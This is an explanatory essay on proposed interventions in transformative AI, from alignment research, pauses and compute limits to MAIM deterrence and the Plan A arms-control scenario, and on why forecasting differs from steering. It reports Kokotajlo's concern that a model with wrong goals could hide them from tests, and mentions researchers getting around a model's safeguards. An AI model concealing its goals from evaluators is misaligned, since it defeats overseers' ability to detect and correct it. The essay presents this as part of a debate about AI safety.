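# Influencing how transformative AI unfolds: the proposed interventions and the case for humility about them

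## What it means to influence the course of AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society are at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. It does not exist yet, but many people who study AI expect it within decades, and some within a few years. A number of them want to influence who builds it, how fast, and with what safeguards. Some do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Others draft laws, campaign for treaties and pauses, or start companies that promise to be careful. All of them are betting that their work now will make a huge and unfamiliar change go better than it otherwise would. The bet may be good, but it is hard to check, and the debate over how confidently anyone should make it uses a few terms from forecasting, decision theory and the evaluation of social programs.

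### How large a change

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought this left a lot of room for judgement, so he added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of several ways. It would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop another technology that then drives the transition. It would also qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at about the cost of human workers. Or the AI could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as with very advanced surveillance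 or autonomous weapons.

People tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, attributed this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means a much milder change. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or either world war.

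Transformative AI is defined by its effects, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September 2026 that people would one day date the arrival of AGI to around that time, and perhaps to his company's model GPT-6 Astra. The organisers of a benchmark on which the model had scored 99.9% replied that a near-perfect score on it does not prove AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that the score fell to 62.7% when the model ran in the benchmark's standard software setup. Questions about transformative AI can be studied without settling this dispute, by looking at what happens to work, science and power.

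AI has not yet changed society on that scale, though its abilities are growing quickly. On November 20, 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Independent groups confirmed it within a day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. The UK's AI Security Institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its hardest simulated company network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that OpenAI's newest model got in on all 12 attempts. But ordinary work is messier, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that AI handles much shorter tasks there than the best-known forecasts imply.

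### Who holds the levers

A lever is something a person or institution can do that could change how AI is built, released or used. An action is a lever only for those able to take it. In a shared house, whoever has access to the thermostat can turn down the heating for everyone, while a guest without access can only ask them to do it.

Influence over AI is about as uneven. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the order forced it to take both down for every user, days after it had unveiled them. By Anthropic's account, the order was prompted by a report from researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration lifts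 restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). A handful of researchers thus influenced a government and, through it, a company, while the people using the models had no part in it.

Companies decide what to train, what precautions to take and when to release, but competition with one another limits how freely each can act alone. Within nine hours on September 12, 2026, the heads of the four biggest AI labs all came out in favor of slower development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, which Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis then endorsed in turn. Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for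 the government. He said that if they did not, the whole thing was either an election-season stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. It was not yet clear whether the four agreed on what "slow" meant.

In July, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were worried about AI that does AI research, because each generation of models could then speed up the development of the next. Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, stresses that the signatories did not call for a pause but wanted the means to slow down to be ready in case they were needed. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman did not, according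 to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*, though he said in an interview published the same day that the industry might have to pace itself. Some of the best-placed people in the field were thus asking the government to act, because, as OpenAI researcher Leo Gao explained, no single actor is willing to stop alone. Their worry has since become more concrete. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

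Investors can attach conditions to the money they supply. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company, which suggests he expected public shareholders to make that work harder. Campaigners and voters influence AI mostly through politicians, and their influence varies with the election calendar. Berkowitz noted that members of Congress had discovered, 51 days before the midterm elections, that they could gain politically by cracking down on AI. A single user can cancel a subscription, but this has almost no effect unless a great many others do the same.

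Knowing where a small change would have a large effect does not help someone who makes the change in the wrong direction. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Places to Intervene in a System*, Donella Meadows retells a story that her teacher Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded system dynamics, liked to tell. Time after time, he would analyse a company, work out where a small shift would have a large effect, and tell the staff. He would find that they already knew the spot by intuition, but that "everyone is pushing it in the wrong direction!"

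### Whether a push helps

A theory of change is the chain of causes by which an action is supposed to lead to a better outcome. For example, a town might put a speed camera outside a school, expecting drivers to notice it and slow down, so that fewer children get hurt. If drivers take a side street with no pavement instead, the chain breaks because it relied on an unstated assumption that they would stay on the same road. Chains in AI are longer. A researcher who publishes a method for catching deception in AI models needs companies to adopt it, the method to keep working on models that do not exist yet, and someone with authority to act on what it finds.

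Even when the hoped-for outcome occurs, the action may not have caused it. An action's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had nobody taken the action. If a man takes a herbal remedy for a cold and recovers in a week, but would have recovered in a week without it, the remedy did nothing. Similarly, when a cautious engineer takes a job at an AI company, her effect is what she does there minus both what the next candidate would have done in the job and what she would have done elsewhere.

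The sign of an intervention is whether its overall effect is good (positive) or bad (negative), regardless of size. An intervention can have good intentions and a plausible theory of change and still have a negative sign. American "Scared Straight" programs took teenagers who had broken the law, or seemed likely to, on visits to prisons, in the hope that seeing life inside would deter them from crime. The programs stayed in use despite evidence that they increased offending. *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2022) reviewed nine trials in which 946 participants were assigned, at random or nearly so, to the visits or to no program. It pooled the seven trials with usable official records of later offending and found that the visits multiplied the odds of offending by about 1.7 (95% confidence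 interval 1.2 to 2.4). If 40 out of 100 teenagers would have offended without the program, roughly 53 would offend with it.

The comparison group exposed the error by indicating what would have happened without the visits. Without that group, an organiser would have seen some teenagers stop offending after a visit and concluded that the visit had worked. Work on transformative AI has no such group, since there is only one world and nobody can rerun it without a given treaty or company. Researchers can test pieces of a plan, such as whether a safeguard stops a known kind of attack, but they cannot run repeated trials of the whole plan.

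### How a small error of confidence reverses a decision

When no trial is possible, people rely on judgement, and they usually turn it into a decision by calculating expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. For example, if an action has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 12 units of harm, compared with what would have happened without it, its expected value is 1.2 units of good.

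0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 6 − 4.8 = +1.2

The action looks worth taking. Now let the chance of success be 50%, and change nothing else.

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 5 − 6 = −1

The same action now does harm on average. If *p* is the chance of success, *B* the benefit and *H* the harm, the expected value is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). Here that threshold is 12/22, or about 54.5%. If someone estimates a 60% chance of success, an overestimate of about five and a half percentage points is enough to erase the expected benefit, and few people can tell 60% from 54% by introspection. The benefit and harm are also guesses. If the harm were 15 units instead of 12, the expected value would be zero even at 60%.

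A plan that can do little harm is less fragile. If the worst the action could do were 1 unit of harm, the break-even chance would drop to 1/11, about 9%, and it would hardly matter whether its backers were 60% or 50% sure. The calculation is sensitive to such differences only when the possible harm is about as large as the possible benefit or larger. Much of the disagreement over AI strategy is about whether a well-meant intervention that goes wrong merely wastes some money and effort or makes the outcome much worse.

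When a small change in a probability could change the result of a calculation, it matters whether a person's "60%" is well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. If it rains on only half of them, she is overconfident. Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts. The AI Security Institute's missed forecast on its hacking test doesn't show that it is poorly calibrated, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90% is wrong one time in ten. A weather forecaster gets a result every day, but someone planning around transformative AI may wait decades to learn whether one judgement was right, and may never find out.

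AI forecasters sometimes say how confident they are in their own estimates. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more and called that view moderately robust. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. Anyone estimating the value of an intervention could report their confidence in the same way.

### Confidence and action

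This raises three questions. Which interventions have people proposed, and how is each meant to work? How much confidence in them does the evidence justify? And could someone foresee transformative AI well in advance and still have little idea how to steer it?

Strategic humility is the view that people should be less sure than they commonly are about which interventions will help. It does not by itself recommend doing nothing. Someone who lowers the probability from 60% to 50% in the example above has a reason to drop that action, but could equally look for one with a smaller downside or fund research to make the estimate more reliable. Doing nothing also has consequences, which are no easier to foresee.

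The philosopher Toby Ord makes this case about the timing of AI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His middle estimate for transformative AI, which he defines a little differently, is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He rejects two easy responses to this uncertainty. One is to pick a convenient date because the experts cannot rule it out, like a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. The other is to wait until the uncertainty clears. Ord expects that to happen only when the events are already under way, and by then only the bluntest and least effective responses will be available.

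## The proposed interventions and how each is meant to work

Ord's argument against waiting doesn't settle what to do instead. People have proposed ways to change the AI systems, the companies that build them, the pace of the work, the rules for release and the society that has to cope with the results. Each proposal has its own theory of change, and usually one step in it matters more than the rest.

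### Safer systems and more careful builders

Alignment researchers develop training methods and ways to check that the methods worked. If they succeed and companies adopt the results, even very powerful systems should do what people want. This mainly assumes that methods developed on today's models will still work on much more capable ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of AI's future, doubts that ordinary trial and error will produce such methods. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he said a smart enough model with the wrong goals might realise this and hide it until it no longer needed to, so tests would find nothing wrong. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) treats deception as an engineering problem,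 since developers can examine a model's internals and better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

Testing is a more modest version of the same idea. Before release, a company or an outside body tries to get the model to do something dangerous, such as break into a network or help someone make a weapon. If the model does it, the company fixes the problem or withholds the model. Testing only helps if a bad result can stop a release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a process for developers to share models with the government before release, but the process is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

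Other people try to change who builds advanced AI. They reason that someone will build it anyway, so careful people should be among the leaders. A careful company can spend more on safeguards and advise governments from experience, and if customers prefer its products, rivals may have to match it. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with versions of this argument. An engineer who joins such a company hopes for the same effect on a smaller scale. The argument assumes that the company does more to make its rivals careful than to make them hurry. Each new company at the frontier adds a competitor, and Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list racing among the things that make AI more dangerous, because developers in a race have less time to be cautious or to notice warning signs.

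### The pace of development

A temporary pause in training more powerful models is meant to give alignment researchers time to catch up and lawmakers time to write rules. But if only some developers stop, the main effect may be to change who is in front. A pause therefore depends on everyone near the frontier stopping, or on the others being too far behind to matter.

Limits on computing power could enforce a slowdown. Code and ideas are easy to copy, but training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can design or make. Whoever controls the chips, or the data centres that hold them, can decide who trains large models. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the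 public from AI. Kokotajlo suggests a narrower rule that might require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving only 20% for research and development.

Either version works only as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of chips. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to change because algorithms keep improving and hardware keeps getting cheaper, and they think governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep up.

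Export controls apply the same idea to other countries. If the United States denies advanced chips to China, Chinese companies should train weaker models, and American companies should gain a lead that they can use for safety work. Amodei has remarked that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead, which is one reason to want a bigger one. But the lead makes AI safer only if the company or government that holds it slows down. If it treats the lead as a reason to press on, it worsens the rivalry without making AI safer.

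### Conditions on release

Under a licensing system, a developer has to satisfy a regulator before it releases a model, much as a drug company does before it sells a medicine. This keeps dangerous models off the market, provided the regulator can tell which ones are dangerous. In an audit, outside experts check the company's safety work. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* provides for "independent verification organizations" for this purpose. The auditors need to see everything relevant and be free to report bad news. It is doubtful that they are free to do so if the company pays them and could hire someone else.

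Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm by making it pay for the harm its products do. The Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* would place a duty of care on developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users. According to the National Law Review, the US Attorney General, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could all sue, for example over a defective design or a failure to warn. Liability depends on a court being able to trace the harm to the product and on the company being able to pay. It is therefore weakest against the worst outcomes. A company that would go bankrupt after a small disaster has no more to lose in a huge one, and human extinction would leave no one to bring a lawsuit.

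Many AI companies have also written their own safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities in advance and commit the company to certain safeguards if a model turns out to have them. The "High" threshold for self-improvement that OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra had reached is part of such a framework. A company can constrain its later choices by making these commitments before it has a finished product to sell. But this works only if the company keeps them when a rival is about to release something better, and it can usually rewrite the framework.

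### Other countries, thieves and the public

A country may be willing to slow AI development if others do, but unwilling to go first. A treaty lets countries slow down together, and verification lets each one check that the others are complying. Verification could mean inspections, monitoring devices or records of where chips go. For the treaty to work, inspectors must catch a country that cheats before it gains a decisive lead. Deterrence relies on a credible threat rather than a promise.

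Security is meant to prevent theft of a trained model, which is essentially a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it, and can then remove its safeguards. If thieves can't get in, fewer groups have dangerous AI, and a company that slows down doesn't have to fear that a rival will steal its model and catch up. This depends on companies keeping out well-funded intelligence services, and Barnett and Scher expect that on the current path companies will build advanced AI before they can do this.

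Campaigners try to make voters care about AI so that politicians act. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, reached millions of readers, including Vice President Vance. In it, superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental tasks, led to human extinction or to a permanent concentration of power. Such a campaign depends on alarm leading to the policy the campaigners want, but a frightened government could instead decide that it must build superintelligence before China does. Training and recruitment programs target far fewer people, bringing talented researchers into alignment and AI policy. Their organizers assume that recruits will stay in those fields, though the same skills are valuable in capabilities research.

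Preparing society reduces the harm if prevention fails. Software developers can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and governments can set up early warning systems. This approach is based on the assumption that the damage will be slow and limited enough for people to recover and learn from it.

### Stopping altogether

Complete strategies combine several interventions, and the most restrictive would stop development of the most advanced AI for years. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for over two decades. They compare four routes the world could take. In the route they favour, governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere. Governments could then call a Halt, a worldwide moratorium that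 might last decades, until researchers had good reason to think it safe to continue.

In the US National Project, the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to gain control over AI worldwide. Light-Touch is close to the present arrangement, with private companies developing AI under little regulation. Under Threat of Sabotage, rival states hold back one another's AI by threatening to disrupt any project that goes too far. Barnett and Scher rated the four routes for the dangers they most want to avoid:

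| Route | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in means that bad values or conditions become permanent, as they might under a stable world dictatorship. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, which follow mainly from their descriptions of each route. They apply to a world that is already on the route, so they don't measure the danger of trying for a Halt and failing. If the more careful countries stopped and the others carried on, the low ratings in the top row would no longer apply. Barnett and Scher concede that a Halt would be difficult to implement and that governments did not yet have the will for one. For now they mainly ask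 governments to build the Off Switch. They think even people who doubt the extinction risk should want it, because it would also help against terrorists.

A US bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled in September 2026 would permanently outlaw superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would also pause advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". The government would also pursue treaties and use export controls to stop anyone abroad from building superintelligence.

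Fear of punishment is thus meant to make American companies stop, and their halt is meant to lead to a ban everywhere, which is the hardest step. The most common objection is that China would carry on. Sanders answers that avoiding the most dangerous AI will take cooperation between the United States and China, and points to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill is also unlikely to pass Congress. The day before the sponsors unveiled it, Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

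Even a willing Congress would have to decide exactly what to ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile account, points out that Sanders's bill also covers any system with any of six "precursor" traits. One is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors had said that today's models can automate such research, so by their own description the bill would outlaw AI already in use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research.

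The sponsors may want to ban such systems early, since waiting for superintelligence itself would be too late. But an early ban makes the bill much broader than its name suggests. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

### Slowing down by threat or by agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way to restrain AI that doesn't require rivals to trust each other. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that deterred nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

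One proposal is based on the fear that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other country, perhaps by making nuclear deterrence useless. Its rivals would therefore want to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and they probably could. Frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that they are hard to put safely underground, the chip supply chain is fragile, and security at most labs is lax. A government that knows this should expect a rush to build superintelligence to fail, and so should not attempt one.

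MAIM would channel that impulse to sabotage into a more orderly process. Governments would tell one another what they would not tolerate and respond to violations in steps, from a warning up to serious sabotage. The clearest red line is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Besides deterrence, they want governments to track chips and secure model weights to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

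Much of the criticism concerns whether governments could detect a project in time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that enforcement by force assumes outsiders can detect and interrupt a project at some point before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the same problem. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections say it would take months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier red lines if those projections turned out to be wrong.

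Abecassis also doubts that the threat would deter anyone, because a country would lose its project whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a country determined to go ahead, because that country would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to slow a rival down. But if the rival still goes ahead, someone has to carry out the sabotage, and the danger of war is then real. Hendrycks and Khoja think that this danger comes from the race for superintelligence itself and would exist without MAIM. If they are right, MAIM should be compared with a disorderly race rather than with peace, and it looks much better by that comparison.

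Plan A would get the same visibility by agreement. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a scenario that runs to 2040, and the project's *AI 2040* describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as essentially an arms control deal between the United States and China. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the deal would work.

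The two governments begin by taking joint control of new chips, which is feasible because so few factories make them. They then trace existing chips from sales records and power use, which the team estimates could find 98.5% of them. All of these chips go into licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors install devices that show what the other side is doing. From the early 2030s the two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts and put billions of AI systems at that level to work on alignment.

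No one would have to trust those systems completely, because they would run in sealed data centres, under constant watch by people and by AI from other companies and countries. Researchers would have to be confident that they had solved alignment, perhaps around 2040, before anyone built superintelligence.

Kokotajlo gave four principles behind Plan A. Governments should buy time, make AI companies publish their research, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the whole arrangement reversible. The last principle addresses a danger that the plan itself creates, because the world's stock of chips would keep growing during the slowdown. If the deal collapsed after several years, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power. Plan A therefore calls for destroying the data centres built since the deal was made if the deal breaks down.

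The plan avoids an even slower pace because the deal might not last. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades and the 2015 agreement with Iran barely two years. The 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed might be enough for a secret project to succeed after a decade or more. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would also eventually let small groups train dangerous AI.

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Taken at face value, these figures imply about a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe.

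0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 0.04  
0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17

That isn't a reason to dismiss the plan, because even a small increase in its chance of adoption could matter. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% without the plan and 15% with it. A campaign that raised the chance of adoption by one percentage point would then lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.35 percentage points, which is a lot for one campaign. The 50% is only an illustration, although Kokotajlo thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. This calculation also leaves out the possibility that governments adopt a weaker deal that then collapses.

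Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects objections from both sides. Many people think superintelligence is not coming soon, in which case Plan A would require large sacrifices for no benefit. Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who believes this should oppose the plan. Nate Soares of MIRI fears that people and AI systems working together on alignment would settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He prefers a full shutdown, which the scenario calls Plan S, though he thinks trying Plan A might produce the evidence that persuades leaders to switch.

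The authors are sympathetic to Plan S but expect such an agreement to be unstable. They also deliberately wrote the scenario to favor the United States, which may make the plan look better than it is. According to Alexander, the United States makes only good decisions throughout, while everyone else behaves realistically.

### Adapting to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the other strategies' shared premise. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet, whose effects may be enormous but will arrive over decades. New methods have to become products, and people then have to reorganise their work around them. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electric power, because owners had to redesign the whole building around it. Quick progress in the laboratory does not refute this view, which concerns what happens afterwards. The acceleration that METR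 reported is harder to reconcile with it, because AI companies have evidently reorganised their own work around AI quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to choosing policies by calculating expected value, as the last section did with its 60% chance of success. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes and no precise model of them. Experts' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather adopt policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their own view of AI proves wrong.

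Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience and sort the policies into four groups. The first strengthens society in general, for example by protecting the free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the capacity to respond, through research funding, transparency rules and more technical expertise in government. The third protects against AI directly, with early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people on all sides could agree on these three groups. The fourth is more divisive. It includes encouraging open models and having several competing regulators, which would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and stay ready to change course.

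### Four choices that divide the strategies

The proposals differ most obviously on speed. People who want to go slower are mainly afraid of losing control, because alignment research takes time and a mistake with superintelligence may be impossible to undo. Among those who oppose slowing down, Trump told the United Nations that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution, and others fear that China will get ahead. Alexander accepts the case for caution, but points out that while researchers make AI safer, the world remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which good AI might help prevent. He thinks the danger of waiting will exceed the danger of going ahead in decades, not centuries. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about speed in the laboratory, since they expect most of the harm to come from how people use AI.

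Another choice is whether few organisations or many should be able to build powerful AI. If there are only a handful of developers, a government can watch them all, and they can agree to stop. Barnett and Scher fear that each additional developer makes both misuse and loss of control more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor fear concentrated power and think that relying on a few models is fragile. When many applications run on the same model, a single flaw exposes all of them, as flaws in Microsoft Windows did when computer worms spread in the 2000s. Plan A tries to address both concerns by letting more companies and countries catch up while applying the same limits to everyone. This would spread the technology widely but give the governments running the scheme a great deal of power over it.

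Openness is a separate question from the number of developers, since many developers could all keep their models secret. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, and no later rule will control every copy. Barnett and Scher therefore expect open release of highly capable models to help terrorists, particularly with biological weapons, which they consider easier to make than to defend against. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information about such weapons is already easy to find, and that restricting access to dangerous materials works whether or not the attacker uses AI. They worry more about shutting out the outside researchers and defenders who would use open models to find problems. Plan A would make the research public, so that anyone could see how companies train their systems, but keep the systems themselves in guarded data centres.

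The last choice is between a national lead and cooperation. Supporters of an American lead most fear that an authoritarian rival will get superintelligence first. Supporters of cooperation fear that the race itself will cause a war or push someone into building a system that nobody can control. They also doubt that the winner would be trustworthy. Kokotajlo warns that superintelligence could end American democracy from within, since a president or company could use it against domestic opponents much more easily than nuclear weapons.

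The same intervention can serve opposing strategies. Export controls help one country to stay ahead, but Sanders and Casar would use them to enforce a worldwide ban. Securing data centres could make the world safer under some strategies but more dangerous under MAIM. A country racing for superintelligence wants its data centres to be as well protected as possible, and Plan A also requires strong protection, so that nobody can steal the models and the AI can't escape. Under MAIM, however, the threat of attack by rivals restrains a data centre's owner, and that threat disappears if rivals can neither see into the data centre nor damage it. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could take as a drastic escalation.

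## Why foreseeing a technology differs from steering it

People who expect transformative AI may be right about what is coming, and roughly when, but wrong about whether a treaty, a pause or a careful new company would help. Similarly, a beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be almost certain she will lose and have no idea which move would improve her chances.

### Three kinds of knowledge

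Let Y be a catastrophe involving AI, and X a law meant to prevent it. A plain forecast, P(Y), is the probability of the catastrophe. A conditional forecast, P(Y given X is observed), is its probability if one learns that the law has passed. An effect estimate compares what would happen if someone put the law in place with what would happen if someone kept it off the books:

P(Y given do(X)) − P(Y given do(not X))

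If the result is negative, the law makes the catastrophe less likely. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" notation to separate acting from observing. It means that someone brings X about regardless of the circumstances that normally lead to it.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. Association covers what people can learn by watching, as when a shop sees from its sales records that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Intervention covers the effects of actions, such as doubling a price. The shop can't learn this effect from its records, because customers may not react as they did to earlier price rises. Counterfactuals, the highest level, cover what would have happened had someone acted differently. Answering a question requires information from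 its own level or a higher one, so passive observation alone can't establish the effect of an action.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, gave these levels a full mathematical treatment. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarizes its proof that, for almost all causal models, observational data leave the effects of interventions undetermined. This means two models can fit everything anyone has observed and still predict different effects from the same action.

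### A perfect forecaster who can't give advice

Suppose 1,000 countries each have their own AI industry, and half of them pass a safety law. A forecaster predicts that a catastrophe will strike 25% of the countries with the law and 15% of those without it, or 20% overall. Her predictions turn out to be exactly right. A minister then asks her whether the law makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

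She doesn't know, because two very different explanations fit her numbers. One possibility is that parliaments pass the law for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as which party won the last election, and the law backfires by driving risky work into secret laboratories, raising the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 25%.

Or perhaps parliaments mostly pass the law when they have good reason to be frightened. Suppose half the countries have reckless AI industries and half have careful ones, with these results:

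| Industry | Countries with the law | Catastrophes | Countries without it | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 35 (35%) |
| Careful | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 75 (15%) |

Now the law lowers the risk by five percentage points in both kinds of country. It looks harmful in the bottom row only because reckless countries are much more likely to adopt it. To find its real effect, one has to ask what would happen if every country had the law, and then if none did:

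P(Y given do(X)) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 17.5%  
P(Y given do(not X)) = 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 22.5%

The forecaster's record is perfect in both stories, even though the law raises the risk by ten points in one and lowers it by five in the other.

Recklessness is a confounder here, a common cause of the law and the catastrophe. If the forecaster knew which industries were reckless, she could make this correction herself. But she would have to assume that there were no other confounders, and Pearl points out that in a case like this the data can neither confirm nor refute that assumption. The parliaments could find out the law's effect by tossing coins to decide whether to pass it, much as in the Scared Straight trials. A forecaster of transformative AI has no such randomized trials and no data like the table above.

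### The argument, premise by premise

The general argument goes as follows.

1. To steer a technology reliably, people need to know which outcome is better and what would move the world towards it. They also need enough power to move it, and the side effects must be small enough not to cancel the benefit.
2. Someone can correctly foresee the technology without having any of these.
3. So correct foresight is not enough for steering.
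4. A good forecasting record is therefore not evidence enough that someone can steer.

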